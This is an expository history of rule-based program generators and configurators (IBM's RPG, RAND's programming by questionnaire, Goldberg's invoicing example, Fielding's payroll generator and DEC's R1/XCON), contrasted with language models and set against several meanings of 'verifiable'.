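# Expert systems and configurators as an alternative to machine learning for generating software: history and limits

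## Rule-based generators and learned models

A program generator is a program that writes another program. Its user supplies a description, a form or a set of answers, and the generator returns runnable code. The idea is nearly as old as programming. Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, wrote that in the 1950s "automatic programming" described assemblers and compilers, which turn a programmer's notation into machine instructions. By 1992 nobody used the phrase that way, and people wanted a tool that starts from the user's need instead.

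People have tried to automate programming in two ways. Since the 1960s, programmers have written rules that turn a user's answers into code. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks on huge collections of text and code to produce programs. Packaged software and general-purpose programming languages, and later neural networks, displaced most rule-based systems. One remaining argument for these systems is that people can read the rules and so should be able to verify what the rules produce. Whether this is true depends on the kind of system and on what "verify" means.

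### The kinds of system

*An Analysis of Application Generators* (Horowitz, Kemper and Narasimhan, 1983) gives a small example of a program generator. The user writes two lines, one naming a file of employees and one requesting a list of names and salaries. In a conventional language, the same report takes a loop, with instructions to open the file, fetch each record, extract two fields and print them. The generator supplies these steps from the user's description of the result. A questionnaire generator restricts the input further, to answers to a fixed list of questions.

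An expert system takes the facts of a case and returns a conclusion or advice. In the 1970s, a Stanford group built MYCIN, a standard example, to advise physicians on antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the group's own account, describes two main parts: a knowledge base, which stores facts and associations about the subject, and an inference engine, the general procedure that applies them. Most of MYCIN's knowledge is written as production rules, which pair conditions with a conclusion, as in "if there is evidence for A and B, conclude that there is evidence for C."

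The engine can work through such rules in either direction. Forward chaining starts from the known facts and applies every rule whose conditions hold. Backward chaining, MYCIN's main method, starts from a goal. To establish C, the engine finds a rule that concludes C from B, then one that concludes B from A. No rule concludes A, so the system prompts the physician for it. The questions therefore depend on the case, whereas a questionnaire generator uses the same list for everyone.

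Many hand-written rules are heuristics, which usually work but are not guaranteed to. In the Stanford account's example of a three-dial safe, trying every combination is sure to open it, while listening for the tumblers is much quicker but may fail. An expert system is a program generator only when its conclusions are decisions about code, such as which file layout to use.

A configurator selects a set of compatible parts to meet a customer's requirements. The parts come from a fixed catalogue and combine only in predefined ways. When the parts are software modules, the configurator is also a program generator. The best-known expert system, R1 (also called XCON), was a configurator for computers. Hotz, Felfernig and colleagues, in *A Short History of Configuration Technologies*, contrast the kind of rule it used with a constraint. The constraint x > y, where x and y are whole numbers from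 1 to 10, describes 45 acceptable pairs and leaves the search for one of them to a general solver. The rule "if x = 10 then y = 9" covers a single pair and mixes knowledge about the product with an instruction on how to proceed.

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a passage of text continues. The passage may be a request in plain English, and the continuation may be a program. During training, an optimisation procedure runs through a vast amount of text and code and adjusts the network's numerical weights so that the network gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. Further training then favours useful answers. Nobody writes rules for building a given kind of program at any stage.

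### One request, two generators

Suppose a small clinic with two doctors and a nurse wants a program to book its appointments. The clinic is invented, but its questionnaire generator follows a real design from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Ginsberg, Markowitz and Oldfather, in *Programming by Questionnaire*, combined a questionnaire in English, a list of every statement that any generated program might need, a set of decision tables, and an "editor" program that processes the other three. For the clinic, the questionnaire might run:

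1. How many practitioners take bookings? One, or several.
2. How long is an appointment? Always the same, set by type of visit, or set by the receptionist.
3. What happens when a slot is full? Refuse the booking, or start a waiting list.
4. How does the program contact patients? Not at all, by text, or by email.
5. Who can cancel? Staff only, or staff and patients.

The receptionist picks one answer to each question, which allows 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 sets of answers. A waiting list is useless if the program cannot contact the patient when a place comes free, so the generator should reject sets that combine these two answers, leaving 60. *Programming by Questionnaire* (Oldfather, Ginsberg and colleagues, 1967), a later RAND report, described a generator that read the answers from seven punched cards and checked them for consistency in this way.

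The editor then works through the decision tables. One row might pair the answers "several practitioners" and "set by type of visit" with statements 210 to 224, which look up an appointment's length by practitioner and type of visit. The editor copies those statements into the program. At the end the clinic has a complete program and a list of the data it must still supply, such as names, opening hours and the length of each type of visit.

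Instead of filling in a questionnaire, the receptionist gives a language model a written request, such as "Write a booking program for a clinic with two doctors and a nurse, and text patients the day before." Software splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the network. The network uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the network again. After many rounds, the text contains a program. In many current systems, the model then repeatedly runs its program, receives the error messages and revises the code.

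In the questionnaire generator, the builders put what they learned about clinics into questions that record how clinics differ, tables that record which code each choice requires, and statements that record how to carry it out. Anyone who can read the notation can find the table row about visit lengths. The language model has no such row, because its ability to write a calendar that refuses double bookings comes from a great many weights acting together, and those weights also help write everything else.

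Both generators fill in details that the receptionist left out, because no request is complete. Rich and Waters gave the example of a cash machine. It is easy to specify that the customer inserts a card, enters a password, chooses an account and selects an amount. That description omits the layout of every screen, the protection of the stored passwords, the response time, and the handling of each possible fault in the machine, the bank's computer and the lines between them. They concluded that an automatic system has to make reasonable assumptions about whatever the user leaves unstated, and explain them so that the user can correct them.

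The clinic's two generators handle unstated requirements differently. If the questionnaire doesn't ask how far ahead a patient may book, every clinic gets the rule that the questionnaire's builders put in the statement list. The language model chooses a rule again for each request, influenced by the programs in its training data and the request's wording. Either rule may suit the clinic badly, and the clinic may not be told about it.

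### When the request was not foreseen

Suppose some of the clinic's patients now need an interpreter, who comes only on Tuesday mornings, so their appointments must fit two people's calendars. The questionnaire has no question about interpreters. The receptionist can do without the feature, have a programmer alter the generated code, or ask the builders to extend the generator with a new question, new statements and new table rows. Extending it is work for specialists. *Programming by Questionnaire* (Oldfather, Ginsberg and Markowitz, 1966), a manual on constructing such generators, required knowledge of the simulation language SIMSCRIPT. The commercial generators that Horowitz and colleagues studied also left room for handwritten code. One IBM product, for example, let developers attach ordinary code where an application had special needs.

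Rich and Waters regarded this limit as a tradeoff that the designers had chosen. People wanted automatic programming to serve end users directly, work in every field and need no human help, but every approach of the time gave up one of those aims to get the other two. Program generators for narrow fields gave up generality, and their special-purpose input languages were, in the survey's words, "essentially useless outside of their domains of applicability". The receptionist can see the limit by reading the whole questionnaire and finding nothing about interpreters. The limit is harder to notice when an available answer looks close enough and the receptionist picks it.

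A user can add the interpreter requirement to a language model's prompt as one more sentence, and the model will nearly always return a program. The program may be correct, or it may check the interpreter's calendar when staff make a booking but not when they move it to another day. The code may not show where the model went beyond familiar patterns, and the clinic may discover the omission only when a patient and a doctor meet without an interpreter. The user can ask the model to list its assumptions, but the list is also generated text and may leave out the one that matters.

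### Verification and validation

Two checks could catch such trouble. Verification compares a program with its specification, the precise statement of what the program must do. Validation checks whether the specification describes what the user wanted. NASA's *SWE-055*, an entry in the agency's software engineering handbook, describes validation as confirming that the right system is being produced and verification as confirming that it is being produced correctly.

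The same entry gives the example of the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost after a ground file supplied trajectory data in English units instead of the metric units the interface documents called for. According to the handbook, the English units followed the requirements, and validating those requirements could have caught the mismatch. If so, checking the file against its requirements alone would not have revealed the error.

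The clinic's program can fail in the same way even if neither it nor the generator has a bug. The receptionist chooses "refuse the booking" for full slots, and the generator produces a program that does so. In the first week of the flu season, the doctors want to squeeze in a feverish child, as they always have, and the program refuses. Testing the program against the receptionist's answers will not reveal the problem, because the answers themselves were wrong.

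### Four meanings of "verifiable"

Even leaving validation aside, people who call a generator verifiable may mean any of four properties: repeatability, traceability, exhaustive testing or provable correctness. A generator can have one without the others.

Repeatability means that a generator returns identical program text whenever it is given the same answers. An inspector who tested the clinic's program on Monday can rely on the result for a copy generated on Friday. This holds only while everything that affects the generator's output stays fixed, including things that do not look like input. Hotz and colleagues note that the outcome of a rule-based configurator depends on the order of its rules, so an engineer who sorts a rule file alphabetically might change the product without altering any rule. Repeatability also does not ensure accuracy, since a generator with a faulty row for visit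 lengths repeats the fault for every clinic that gives the same answers.

Traceability means being able to name, for each line of the program, the rule and the answer that put it there. When the receptionist finds that nurse appointments run ten minutes too long, the builders can trace the offending line to a table row, correct the row, and list the other clinics whose programs contain it. Engineers also want to trace each requirement to the code that meets it, since a requirement that leads to no code is a missing feature. NASA includes such two-way traceability tables among the things to evaluate during verification. In guidance on health-care software, NIST (1996), the US standards institute, treats traceability to system requirements as one of the things that verification and validation help to establish. A complete trace shows where a line came from, but not whether the rule behind it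 is a good one.

Exhaustive testing means generating and testing every program the generator can produce. For the clinic's five questions that is 60 programs, perhaps a week's work. But twenty independent yes-or-no questions allow 1,048,576 programs, which would take about two years to test at one minute each. Thirty questions would take about two thousand years.

Testing every program also doesn't mean testing each one on every input. A single practitioner's day of 32 quarter-hour slots, each free or taken, has more than four billion possible states, and a tester will try a few dozen, so it matters which ones they choose. After the Mars Polar Lander flew with logic errors that testing had missed, NASA recorded the lesson that tests should cover at least the full operational range of the parameters.

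Provable correctness means that a mathematical argument covers all the cases at once. Suppose the specification requires that no practitioner ever has two overlapping bookings, though one may start just as another ends. An empty calendar satisfies this. If the program adds a booking only after checking that it overlaps none of that practitioner's existing bookings, the addition preserves the property. Cancelling a booking cannot create an overlap, and moving one is a cancellation followed by an addition. So the property holds after any sequence of these operations, including sequences that no tester would think of. The argument assumes that the program handles one request at a time. If two receptionists submit bookings at the same moment, both checks may succeed before either booking reaches the calendar, and the proof no longer applies.

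Engineers can apply such a proof to the generator, to cover every program it will write, or to each program it produces, which is called output checking. Both approaches need an exact specification, which can be hard to read. Rich and Waters wrote one in formal logic for a very small function that converts a string such as "132" to its value as an octal (base-eight) number, here 90. They conceded that it was far from obvious that their formula guaranteed the right value, so a proof that a program satisfied the formula would leave the same doubt.

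## Programs generated from questionnaires, 1959 to 1978

In the 1950s many businesses did their accounts on punched-card machines rather than computers. The IBM 407 accounting machine, for example, read the cards, added up the figures and printed a report. An operator changed the report by moving wires on a plugboard, a panel with separate areas for input, calculation and output. IBM hoped to sell these customers its 1401 computer, but many were reluctant to hire programmers. The Report Program Generator (RPG) let them fill in forms instead of writing programs.

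On ibm-1401.info's page *RPG (Report Program Generator)*, former IBM staff and customers recall the origins of RPG. Its lead planner, Barbara Wood, had installed accounting machines for customers and thought about applications "as a plugboard wirer, not as a programmer". RPG therefore had forms for input, calculation and output, like the areas of the IBM 407 accounting machine's control panel. Histories usually date RPG to 1959, but Bill Worthington remembers an instructor announcing it in January 1961, while he was taking IBM's 1401 programming course.

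The user wrote the report's requirements on the forms and punched them onto cards. According to IBM's *Report Program Generator* manual for the 1401, the computer turned this source deck into an object program, which then read the data cards and printed the report. IBM's *Disk and Tape Operating Systems Report Program Generator Specifications* (1966) treats the two steps as separate functions, "program-generating" and "data processing". Fargo, a related IBM product, combined them. According to IBM's *Fargo* manual, the user placed control cards among the parts of the Fargo deck and the data cards at the end, and the 1401 generated the program steps as it loaded the deck.

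Some people found the forms easier to fill in than others did. IBM (1968) told readers of a later RPG manual that they needed some understanding of punched-card processing but no programming experience. After three weeks learning to program, Worthington returned to his bank, where he and a colleague tried to make sense of RPG and gave up. Gary Mokotoff, who recognised the logic of the 407 panel in the forms, ran a software company entirely on RPG from 1968 to 1993.

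RPG users still had to fill in blanks with information such as field names and calculations. A group at RAND replaced the blanks with choices.

### Programming by questionnaire at RAND

Ginsberg and colleagues published their first report on the method in April 1965. They wrote two years later that their purpose was to reduce the cost and time of producing large programs, particularly simulations of parts of the US Air Force's logistics system. Their example was a job shop, a workshop in which each order, or job, visits several machines in its own sequence and queues at each one. A planner can use a simulation to test a new way of running the shop without disrupting real work. Most job shops behave alike and differ in a few policies, so a programmer who writes each simulation from scratch repeats most of the work.

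The builders of the generator did the work common to all the generated programs once, when they wrote the questionnaire, the statement list and the decision tables. The editor contained nothing specific to job shops. Ginsberg and colleagues printed the whole editor program in their 1966 manual, so another team could build a generator for a different subject by writing a new questionnaire, statement list and set of decision tables.

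The generator turned the seven answer cards into a program and a list of the data the program needed. The planner then only had to punch the data onto cards in the required layout, put them behind the program deck and submit everything to the computer. The simulation printed interim reports on the use of the shop's resources, jobs and queues during the run, and a summary at the end.

RAND's summary of the 1967 report gives cost and time savings as the aim but does not measure them. A generator takes more work to build than any one of its programs takes to write, so the method is worthwhile only if enough people want different versions. The report also explains the simulation's routines and variables to programmers who knew SIMSCRIPT, the language of the generated programs, and they could use the explanation to change a simulation by hand. Programmers were still interested in the technique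 in 1973, when an article in *Communications of the ACM* presented programming by questionnaire as an effective way to use decision tables.

### Three questions, ten programs

A much smaller job-shop generator, invented here, shows how the components fit together. It asks three questions:

1. When a machine falls free, which waiting job goes next? The first to arrive, the shortest, or the one with the earliest due date.
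2. Does the shop record due dates? Yes or no.
3. Can the machines run overtime? Yes or no.

There are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 sets of answers. A shop that does not record due dates cannot rank its jobs by them, which excludes two sets, one with overtime and one without, and leaves ten. A shop that does record due dates may still serve jobs in order of arrival, and its planner may want that combination to see how many jobs would finish late.

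The statement list, in English instead of SIMSCRIPT, has fourteen entries:

```
 1  When a job arrives, note the time.
 2  Note the job's due date.
 3  Put the job in the queue for its first machine.
 4  When a machine falls free, look at its queue.
 5  Take the job that joined the queue first.
 6  Take the job that needs the least time on this machine.
 7  Take the job with the earliest due date.
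 8  Run the job, then send it to its next queue or, if it is done, note the time.
 9  At the end of the shift, let each machine finish its job.
10  Stop the machines until morning.
11  Run the machines until the queues are empty, and count the extra hours.
12  Print the average time that jobs spent in the shop.
13  Print the share of jobs that finished late.
14  Print the overtime hours.
```

The decision table connects answers to statements. The editor applies every row that matches the planner's answers. A dash means the answer to that question does not matter.

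| Next job | Due dates recorded | Overtime | What the editor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | copies 1, 3, 4, 8, 9 and 12 |
| First to arrive | – | – | copies 5 |
| Shortest | – | – | copies 6 |
| Earliest due date | Yes | – | copies 7 |
| Earliest due date | No | – | rejects the answers |
| – | Yes | – | copies 2 and 13 |
| – | – | No | copies 10 |
| – | – | Yes | copies 11 and 14 |

A planner who chooses order of arrival, no due dates and no overtime gets this program:

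```
When a job arrives, note the time.
Put the job in the queue for its first machine.
When a machine falls free, look at its queue.
Take the job that joined the queue first.
Run the job, then send it to its next queue or, if it is done, note the time.
At the end of the shift, let each machine finish its job.
Stop the machines until morning.
Print the average time that jobs spent in the shop.
```

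Another planner ranks jobs by due date, records the dates and allows overtime:

```
When a job arrives, note the time.
Note the job's due date.
Put the job in the queue for its first machine.
When a machine falls free, look at its queue.
Take the job with the earliest due date.
Run the job, then send it to its next queue or, if it is done, note the time.
At the end of the shift, let each machine finish its job.
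Run the machines until the queues are empty, and count the extra hours.
Print the average time that jobs spent in the shop.
Print the share of jobs that finished late.
Print the overtime hours.
```

The data lists differ too. Both planners must supply the number of machines, the length of a shift, and each job's arrival time, route and running times, but the second must also supply due dates.

Fourteen statements and eight table rows are enough for ten programs because each option affects only its own part of the program. Statements 5, 6 and 7 go in the same place, and the editor can insert or omit the overtime report without changing anything around it. Many options in real business programs cannot be separated this way.

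### One invoice per order, or one per customer

Goldberg, in *Automatic Programming* (1975), described a more ambitious project at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York. Many small businesses could benefit from computers if programming cost less, she wrote, but they vary greatly. One approach was to write a large stock of program fragments covering the common ways of performing each business function. The system would then ask a firm about its needs and select, modify and combine fragments to meet them.

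Her example is a program that turns orders into invoices. Suppose a customer orders three lamps, and later orders two lamps and a desk. If the supplier sends an invoice for each order, the program is simple to write in a conventional language such as PL/I, IBM's general-purpose language of the time. For each order, a single loop copies the customer's details and the items onto an invoice, looks up the prices, adds tax and prints the result.

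If the supplier prefers to send each customer one invoice for all the orders in a period, the program cannot finish the first invoice until it has read every order, because the last one may come from the same customer. Goldberg's second PL/I program therefore begins with a loop that groups the orders by customer and adds up the quantities when a customer has ordered an item more than once. Another loop then produces an invoice from each group, so the lamp customer receives one invoice for five lamps and a desk.

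The two requests differ by a few words, but Goldberg thought it would probably be easier to write the second program from scratch than to modify the first. The first program is simple because each invoice needs only one order, so the same loop can read the input and prepare the output. The answer "one per customer" requires rearranging the program, whereas a new answer in the job-shop generator adds only a statement or two.

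Other decisions that look small to a business cause the same trouble. If the supplier wants each order to go to the invoicing program as soon as a clerk enters it, instead of in a batch, the invoicing program needs only modest changes, but the system's programs have to call one another differently. A customer file too large for the computer's main memory requires different commands from one that fits. Whoever writes PL/I fragments must therefore understand both the business and data processing, and Goldberg considered it impossible to find people skilled in both.

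Her first PL/I program also contains an error. It shows the price times the quantity on each item's line, but adds only the unit price to the invoice total. An order for three $20 lamps shows $60 on the lamp line but adds only $20 to the total. If a generator kept this code as a fragment, every firm that chose one invoice per order would undercharge its customers. A tester who tried only orders with a quantity of one for each item would see correct totals.

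The group's remedy was a new notation, the Business Definition Language. The programmer draws a box on a screen for each department or clerk, joins the boxes with paths, and labels each path with the documents that travel along it. In one example, a billing department receives orders and sends documents to inventory control and sales analysis. The drawing is part of the program, and a department starts work when documents have arrived on all its incoming paths. The programmer can open a box and draw the smaller steps inside it.

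When further drawing no longer helps, the programmer fills in a table that defines the outgoing document line by line. The PL/I program describes what to do with each order as it comes in, while the table describes each part of the finished invoice and where it comes from. Changing from one invoice per order to one per customer affects few of the lines:

| Part of the invoice | One invoice per order | One invoice per customer |
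|---|---|---|
| Invoices | One for each order | One for each group of orders with the same customer number |
| Items | One for each item on the order | One for each group of items with the same item number, across those orders |
| Quantity | The quantity ordered | The sum of the quantities in the group |
| Name, address, prices, tax, total | As defined | No change |

With such a table, a generator could store the two versions as small alternative fragments and leave the rest of the program unchanged. Goldberg wanted the whole language to work this way, so that options that are independent in the business would not affect the same piece of program.

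The drawback was slow execution. In the table, the customer's name and address each have their own instruction to find the customer's record, so a programmer can change one without touching the other, but a computer that follows the instructions literally finds the record twice. Goldberg expected whole programs translated this way to run unacceptably slowly, and the group was still working on methods to remove the repetition automatically.

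Local changes solved only part of the problem, because someone also had to write the questions. The group was building a prototype in which a business expert would choose a fixed set of questions and state how each answer combined the fragments. Customers would be able to answer the questions in any order. Goldberg was confident that such a system could be built, but less sure that a business expert could write the questions and instructions or that the resulting programs would meet customers' needs. She planned extensive studies with both experts and customers.

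### Questionnaires for small firms

By then IBM already offered the Application Customizer Service, which produced business programs from answers to multiple-choice questions. *Automatic programming through English dialogue* (Heidorn, 1977) cites a 1971 manual for the service. Each customer received a version of one very general program for an application such as billing. The questionnaires covered specific office tasks, including paying suppliers (*Application Customizer Service System/3 (Model 10) Card Accounts Payable Questionnaire*) and labor distribution, the allocation of wages to jobs or departments (*Application Customizer Service System/3 (Model 10) Card Labor Distribution Questionnaire*).

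Both were for the System/3, a small business computer that IBM first delivered in January 1970. A product report from that year, *IBM System/3*, lists a starting rental of $945 a month, with software, training and engineering help costing extra. A firm that could barely afford the machine had good reason to avoid paying a programmer as well.

Noah Prywes, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, considered services, including IBM's, that assembled programs from prefabricated components in a survey that forms part of *Research on Automatic Program Generation* (1974), by Ramirez, Rin and colleagues. He saw a pressing need for automation because software cost about twice as much as hardware in 1970, and one projection put the ratio at ten to one by 1985. But he found that customers of these services still needed programmers to select components and set their parameters, and often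 needed extra programs for functions that the components lacked. They also had to fit their business to the package.

Prywes suggested a test for a related proposal, a generator specialising in inventory control. Shortages of oil and other materials at the end of 1973 had given firms and governments an urgent new task. He asked whether the generator could have produced, almost at once, a system for conserving oil and planning its use. If so, he thought, its value would plainly have justified its cost. He doubted that prefabricated parts could adapt when technology or economic conditions changed quickly.

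He preferred to generate programs from a formal description of the data. His colleagues had built a generator that read descriptions of an existing file and a desired file, then wrote a PL/I program to convert one into the other. In a sample run, a trained person needed 40 minutes to write the descriptions and three attempts to get an error-free program. Ramirez and colleagues reported that this took much less time than writing the program by hand, but gave no timing for the handwritten version. The generator handled only one input file and one output file, and its users had to learn its notation.

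### Writing the questions

Payroll suited questionnaires because every employer performs the same basic steps, but with different rates, deductions and reports. *An Automatic Programming System to Generate Payroll Programs* (Fielding, 1978), a master's thesis at Rhodes University in South Africa, described a generator that used a person's answers to questions at a console to write a payroll program in COBOL, the usual business language of the period.

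Most employers who did not write their own payroll program bought a package with routines for every facility anyone might want, then set its parameters to select the ones they needed. Fielding reported that some customers had taken years to set the parameters of certain packages correctly. The packages were also larger than any one customer needed and very difficult to alter. Her generator included only the facilities the user wanted, and it wrote COBOL instead of a more efficient low-level language so that users could read and amend the program.

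She also thought a conversation had advantages over a paper questionnaire like RAND's. The program skipped questions that earlier answers had made irrelevant, checked each reply immediately, and let the user go back to the last question they knew they had answered correctly.

Fielding's program built a flowchart as the user answered its questions. It started with a very general payroll outline of linked boxes and repeatedly replaced boxes with more detailed structures until the outline described the user's payroll. The program could also repeat a structure or insert one inside another, whereas RAND's editor only selected lines from a finished list. A separate program, the Format Editor, asked about the layout of files and reports, and a final program combined the flowchart and the layouts into COBOL.

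At the layout stage, the questionnaire switched from plain English questions to a notation. To print a figure on a payslip, the user typed its item number from a list, then a pattern of hash marks for the digits, and had to count the spaces between columns. This would have been familiar to anyone who could lay out a report for the 407, but a manager without that experience might not have been able to do it.

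Fielding's account also bears on Goldberg's doubt about business experts. Fielding had no guidelines, so she designed the questions by trial and error. She listed what a payroll program needed, wrote questions to discover what the user wanted, found needs she had missed, and started again, until she seemed to have a question for most facilities. She wrote that this was probably the most time-consuming part of the project and one that "cannot be easily described or formalized". Fielding was a programmer working on a subject she had chosen for its straightforward logic. A payroll clerk would have faced the same task without her training, and would also have had to specify how each answer changed the flowchart.

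IBM's researchers hoped that conversation in ordinary English would replace a fixed list. Heidorn's 1976 paper *Automatic Programming Through Natural Language Dialogue* compared four projects with this aim. His own project was meant to extend products like the customizer, which he still described in 1977 as currently existing. A user would discuss a business's requirements with the system, which would then write the program.

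Goldberg's group had begun work on the same idea. She said the system would need a model of how businesses work so that it could ask sensible questions. It would also have to use information that nobody had anticipated and detect conflicts in a user's statements. She expected no immediate results. Prywes pointed out that the language systems then being demonstrated had vocabularies of a few hundred words, and he estimated that describing a real application would take tens of thousands. Someone would also have to supply the meanings of those words and the knowledge behind them, and he could see no quick way to enter it all.

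## The R1/XCON configurator, 1978 to 1993

R1 configured computer hardware and did not write software. It matters here because it was the main commercial proof that hand-written rules could do a complicated configuration job, and because the people who ran it recorded what was needed to keep the rules correct.

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts of a computer far more freely than most manufacturers did, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Customers ordered parts that would not work together, or left out parts they needed. Technical editors examined each order and wrote assembly instructions for the technicians. Polit, a member of DEC's AI staff, recalled in *R1 And Beyond* that this step was a bottleneck and that many attempts to automate it had failed.

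John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, took up the problem in December 1978. In *The Formative Years* (1981), he recalled that he nearly started with Digital's older PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many components as the new VAX-11/780 and vaguer rules for combining them. He chose the VAX, and later thought that Digital would probably never have adopted R1 otherwise. The company's staff called the program XCON.

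### Recognising the next step

*R1* (McDermott, 1980) divides what a configurer must know into facts about components and rules for combining them. Digital offered about 420 components for the VAX, and a configurer needed about eight properties of each, such as its voltage, size or required controller. R1 kept these facts, more than 3,300 in all, in a database. Little of the knowledge about combining components had been written down, so McDermott got it from Digital's experts and encoded it as 480 production rules. Of these, 96 start a subtask and 384 extend a partly finished configuration. Another 292 rules do general work such as counting parts and printing the results.

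R1 holds a description of the order and of the partly built system in a working memory. It then repeats a recognise-act cycle, in which it finds every rule whose conditions match the working memory, picks one, and carries out its actions. These actions change the working memory, so different rules match on the next cycle.

Four of the rules for assigning power supplies, simplified here, show how this works. A unibus adaptor connects the main machine to a unibus, a shared line for devices such as printers and terminals.

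```
A  If a module is in a cabinet, the cabinet has space for its power supply
   and a supply is available, put the supply in that space.
B  If the module is a unibus adaptor, the cabinet has space for its supply,
   and a supply and an H7101 regulator are available,
   put the supply and the regulator in that space.
C  If no supply is available, add one of the right voltage and frequency
   to the order.
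D  If the module is a unibus adaptor and no H7101 regulator is available,
   add one to the order.
```

When R1 has placed an adaptor and has both a supply and a regulator available, rules A and B both match. R1 applies B, because B uses every fact that A uses and at least one more. McDermott could therefore state the ordinary case once and write each exception as a longer rule, without going back to add "unless the module is a unibus adaptor" to A.

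He also grouped the rules by subtask. R1 had 84 subtasks with about eight rules each, and every rule's conditions named its subtask, so only a handful of rules were candidates at any moment. One rule in each group had only the subtask's name as a condition. More specific rules took priority, so this rule fired only when no other rule in the group could, and it closed the subtask.

On 20 sample orders, R1 handled an average of 88 components in 1,056 cycles and two and a half minutes of processor time. It almost never had to undo a step, because it made decisions in an order where none depended on a later one. Human configurers, especially novices, often made decisions in the wrong order and had to backtrack.

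### Fitting the boards for one order

McDermott printed R1's full output for an order of 142 components, which included a packaged VAX, extra memory, disk and tape drives, terminals and a line printer. The most intricate part of the job was placing the unibus modules, for which R1 had 256 rules. A module is a set of circuit boards that controls one or more devices. The boards plug into a backplane, a frame with four or nine slots. Backplanes go into boxes, which go into cabinets.

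The order needed seven modules. R1 began by sorting them into the best sequence along the bus, first by how urgently each could interrupt the processor and then by how fast it transferred data. The sequence was a direct-memory interface, a disk controller, four multiplexers (each connecting several terminals) and a printer controller.

Each module must then go into a backplane with the right wiring. A box has room for five four-slot backplanes. One voltage regulator feeds the first two positions and another feeds the rest, and each can supply only limited power. All the modules in a backplane must draw on the same regulator, so a nine-slot backplane can usually replace two four-slot ones, but not the second and third. A full-width board does not fit in a backplane's first or last slot. A multiplexer needs space for a connection panel in the same cabinet. If the bus becomes too long or too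 heavily loaded, the configurer must insert a repeater, which also takes up space.

This order had two unibuses, each with its own box. One of R1's rules steers the next module away from a box that already holds more modules than a box on the other bus. R1 ended with this arrangement:

| Box | Modules, in bus order |
|---|---|
| 1 | Direct-memory interface, multiplexer, multiplexer |
| 2 | Disk controller, multiplexer, multiplexer, printer controller |

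The modules in each box were in the best sequence. The disk controller took up six slots of a nine-slot backplane and left the other three empty. R1's rules filled such slots with continuity cards, which carried the signal onward.

If the modules had not fitted, R1 would have tried again with small changes to the best sequence, then with any reordering that saved space, and finally with another box added to the order. The first arrangement worked for 18 of the 20 sample orders, and the other two took three attempts each.

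The printout also listed what was wrong with the order. The customer had asked for ten disk drives of one type, but their controller could run only eight. R1 configured eight and noted that the customer might have forgotten a second controller. It added five small parts, including an H7101 regulator. It also assigned a 25-foot cable to a disk drive that, by its own estimate, needed more than 36 feet. R1 had no information about the customer's room, so it laid the equipment out in a line and used the longest suitable cable on the order.

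### What the experts forgot to mention

McDermott spent five or six days learning the task, read two manuals several times, and had a program of about 250 rules by April 1979. It configured simple orders correctly but made many mistakes on complicated ones.

McDermott had asked the experts about each subtask and pressed them for exceptions, and they assured him that they had told him everything relevant. When they saw R1's output, they would "look at me strangely," he wrote, and ask how the program could have done that. The missing condition usually seemed obvious once explained. McDermott suspected that configurers store their knowledge in a way that makes it hard to list the conditions for an action in the abstract, though they notice at once when one has been broken.

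McDermott then turned to collecting R1's mistakes. An expert would point to a fault, and McDermott would find the rule that caused it, which was usually easy because he knew which subtask R1 had been working on. He then asked what the expert would have done instead and what would have prompted it. Sometimes he only had to copy the rule and add a condition to the copy. More often the new condition depended on information that R1 did not have, so he also had to write rules to gather it. By September 1979 R1 had about 750 rules, with twice as many for special situations as for the basic task.

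The experts swore that they had given McDermott all the knowledge needed for two subtasks, so he wrote ordinary procedures for those instead of rules. They had left some knowledge out, and his team later replaced the procedures with about 25 rules.

Fielding had the same difficulty with her payroll questions. McDermott had an advantage because an expert could spot a misplaced board in a drawing of a cabinet much more easily than a payroll clerk could spot a mistake in a COBOL program.

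### Fifty orders and six experts

Digital tested R1 in October and November 1979 on the 50 most recent orders. Six experts checked the output in batches of ten. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details that human configurers did not normally work out. After each batch, McDermott corrected the rules, an engineer corrected the component data, and R1 reran the orders it had got wrong. R1 eventually configured every order correctly, and the experts recommended that Digital start using the program.

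The test shows that experts could find R1's mistakes and that the team could fix them quickly. It does not measure the accuracy of any one version, because the team repaired R1 between batches. Success on a corrected order is weak evidence of success on the next order, which may contain a combination that nobody has tried.

The experts had to read every configuration because, as McDermott wrote, the criterion for a complete one "does not reside in any simple test". Judging completeness took specific knowledge of each component and its relations with others. The criterion for a good physical arrangement could be stated more briefly, since no two panels can occupy the same space, but it too required knowledge of individual parts.

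R1's rules were also its specification. A sorting program has a separate, short specification, which is that the items must be in order and none missing, and a tester can apply it without knowing how the program works. But a full description of a correct VAX would have been much like R1's rules, drawn from the same experts and with the same omissions. Digital could check that R1 followed its rules, but it relied on experts looking at the results for evidence that the rules were right.

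McDermott worried that some of R1's supporters thought of it as a program, which would one day have no bugs, when they should have thought of it as an expert, which would always make occasional mistakes. He wondered whether a large corporation would be "emotionally prepared" to give real responsibility to programs it knew to be fallible.

R1 correctly added missing parts to incomplete orders, which was one of the main reasons for building it, but in July 1980 a manager at the plant using R1 complained that this made it less helpful. About a fifth of orders arrived incomplete, and the plant assembled what it could while someone asked the customer about the rest. R1's drawings included parts that the plant did not have. The team changed R1 to configure such orders twice, the second time leaving out any component that lacked something it needed.

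### Rules, orders, accuracy and savings

R1's rule counts are better documented than its other figures. McDermott recorded them for the first two years. Polit gave the often-quoted figure of 2,500 in a 1983 conference talk. KubeDojo's online history *The Rule-Based Fortune* takes later counts from a 1984 retrospective by Judith Bachant of Digital and McDermott. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the count after seven years, and *Modeling Object Oriented Constraint Programs in Z*, a later paper on configuration, gives one for 1989.

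| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| 1982 | 2,000 | KubeDojo |
| 1983 | 2,500 | Polit |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |
| 1989 | 17,000 | *Modeling Object Oriented Constraint Programs in Z* |

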